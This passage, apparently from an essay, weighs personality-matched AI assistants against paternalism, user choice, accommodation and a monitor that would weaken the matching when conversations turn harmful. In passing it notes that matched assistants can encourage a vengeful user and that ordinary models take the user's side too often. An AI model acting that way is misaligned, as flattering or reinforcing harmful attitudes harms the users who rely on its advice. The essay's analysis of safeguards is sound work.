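A perfectly matched assistant doesn't pull Ruth in either direction, so it slows her change by exactly the share of conversation it takes up. An assistant more reserved than she is pulls her the other way. A score of 1.27 is realistic, because the reserved version of GPT-5 Chat scored that on extraversion in Eder and colleagues' experiment. The rest of the example is invented. No study has estimated *k* for chatbots, and people may not become more like those they talk to at all. Ruth may also be content at 2.0, in which case slower change does her no harm.

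### The objection from paternalism

Someone might accept every example so far and still object that matching is the respectful option. On this view, if Tom wants a worried assistant and Ruth wants to practise alone, a developer who gives them something else "for their own good" is being paternalistic, because the developer is overriding the choices of competent adults based on an opinion about how they should live. Gârbacea argues that ordinary assistants already do this by imposing the tastes of a mostly Western, educated group of raters on everyone.

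The objection is right about designs that try to change users without their permission. A developer that secretly tried to cure Tom's anxiety would be interfering in his life, even if it succeeded. The same applies to an assistant that secretly trained Ruth to enjoy parties. Gabriel also counts autonomy as part of well-being, so a developer can't claim to serve users' interests while ignoring what they choose.

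An assistant can decline to mirror a user without overriding her. Ruth filled in a questionnaire about what she is like but didn't choose an assistant, so the developer has no choice of hers to override. If she later says, "I'd rather practise on my own," the assistant should help her do that, though it can mention once that a mock interview with a friend would probably help. Like a good colleague, it gives her a reason and leaves the decision to her.

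Autonomy also counts against strong matching, because people can't decide against something they never hear about. The interview reply at α = 7 effectively made the decision about the friend for the user, based on a personality score, and presented the rest as a complete plan. Gârbacea, who defends personalization, holds that real autonomy includes being able to form and revise preferences as well as having them satisfied.

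The hard case is a user who knows all this and still wants the matching personality. Suppose Tom tries a calm assistant and a worried one for a month each, reads a fair account of the risks, and picks the worried one. He should probably get it, as long as it doesn't encourage anything dangerous, because by then the developer is no better informed than he is about what suits him. But most users will never make this comparison and will use whatever default the company sets.

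### Choosing a profile, accommodating, or turning the alignment down

The traits a user has may not be the ones they want in an assistant, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. After the inventory, a developer could ask for each of the five traits whether the user would like an assistant with more of it, less of it or the same amount, which takes less than a minute. Gârbacea wants users to be able to override any preference a system has inferred, reset their profile, or set preferences by hand.

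Existing methods could fit a chosen profile as easily as a real one. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues raised one test person's scores by a point on every trait and refitted the model to the invented profile. By their measure, the steered model followed the change slightly further than a model given the answers in its prompt (2.70 against 2.47). They tried this with only one person and don't explain the scale clearly, but the result shows that steering doesn't depend on anyone having the profile.

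Letting users choose has limits, however, since the manager would choose an admiring assistant. Users may also confuse the assistant they want with the person they want to become. Maya might pick a highly conscientious assistant that does all her organizing, and she would be no better organized herself. That is fine if she wants her taxes done, but if she wants to become more organized, she needs something more like the coaching app in Stieger and colleagues' trial.

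Accommodation works better than mirroring in all the cases above. Tom gets a calm reply, Maya gets one small task at a time, and the interview candidate rehearses alone before trying it with a friend. Accommodation also fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal that an AI should meet the standard of a good assistant, regardless of the user's immediate preferences. Such an assistant stays aware that it may have misjudged what someone wants, and it applies their preferences from one situation to another only with good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know the answer. It also lets their values change without manipulating them.

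The standard is vague, and someone has to fill in the details. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, but that political process hasn't happened. Accommodating a user's traits can also turn into expecting too little of her. An assistant that knows Ruth is an introvert might stop mentioning dinners altogether, just as an unsociable assistant would. So it has to keep offering options she is less likely to choose given her profile. It also has to know what Ruth is trying to achieve, which her 120 answers about her character don't include.

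The third remedy is the monitoring system that Zhu and colleagues propose, which would weaken the alignment when conversations turned harmful. It would help with a matched assistant that had begun to encourage a vengeful user, but it has several problems as a general safeguard.

The monitor would often raise false alarms. Suppose 1% of conversations reinforce something harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In a million conversations it would flag 9,000 harmful ones and 49,500 harmless ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be wrong. It would also miss gradual harm. Each time Ruth declines an invitation, her decision is reasonable, and only a full year's record could show that she has lost touch with her colleagues. The company would have to keep and analyse a year of her conversations to see this, which is a serious drawback for a safety feature.

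The timing is also bad, because the monitor would change the assistant's personality when the user is most distressed. Tom might find the assistant suddenly unfamiliar in the middle of a crisis. If the method has only one α for all traits, as the published formula for Personality Activation Search suggests, turning it down would also weaken any traits that were helping. Even setting α to 0 would not guarantee good advice, since ordinary models already take the user's side too often.

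A developer could avoid much of this by setting limits in advance. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements, so users can tailor a model only within limits set by others. Gârbacea sorts behaviours by how far a system may adapt them. Tone, format and level of detail can be personalised, topics that involve values or vulnerable people need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone.

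Trait matching doesn't fit neatly into one of those categories, because at α = 7 it changed the advice the user received as well as the tone. A cap on α would keep the assistant closer to the reply at α = 4, but a developer would have to find the right cap by testing what the advice leaves out, which the Aligned Score doesn't measure. The limits could also differ by trait. There is little reason to let an assistant mirror neuroticism or the dark triad at all, so a developer could leave the answers about those traits out of the fitting. If Tom agrees, the assistant could still take into account that he worries easily, for instance by giving the good news first when it reports a problem.
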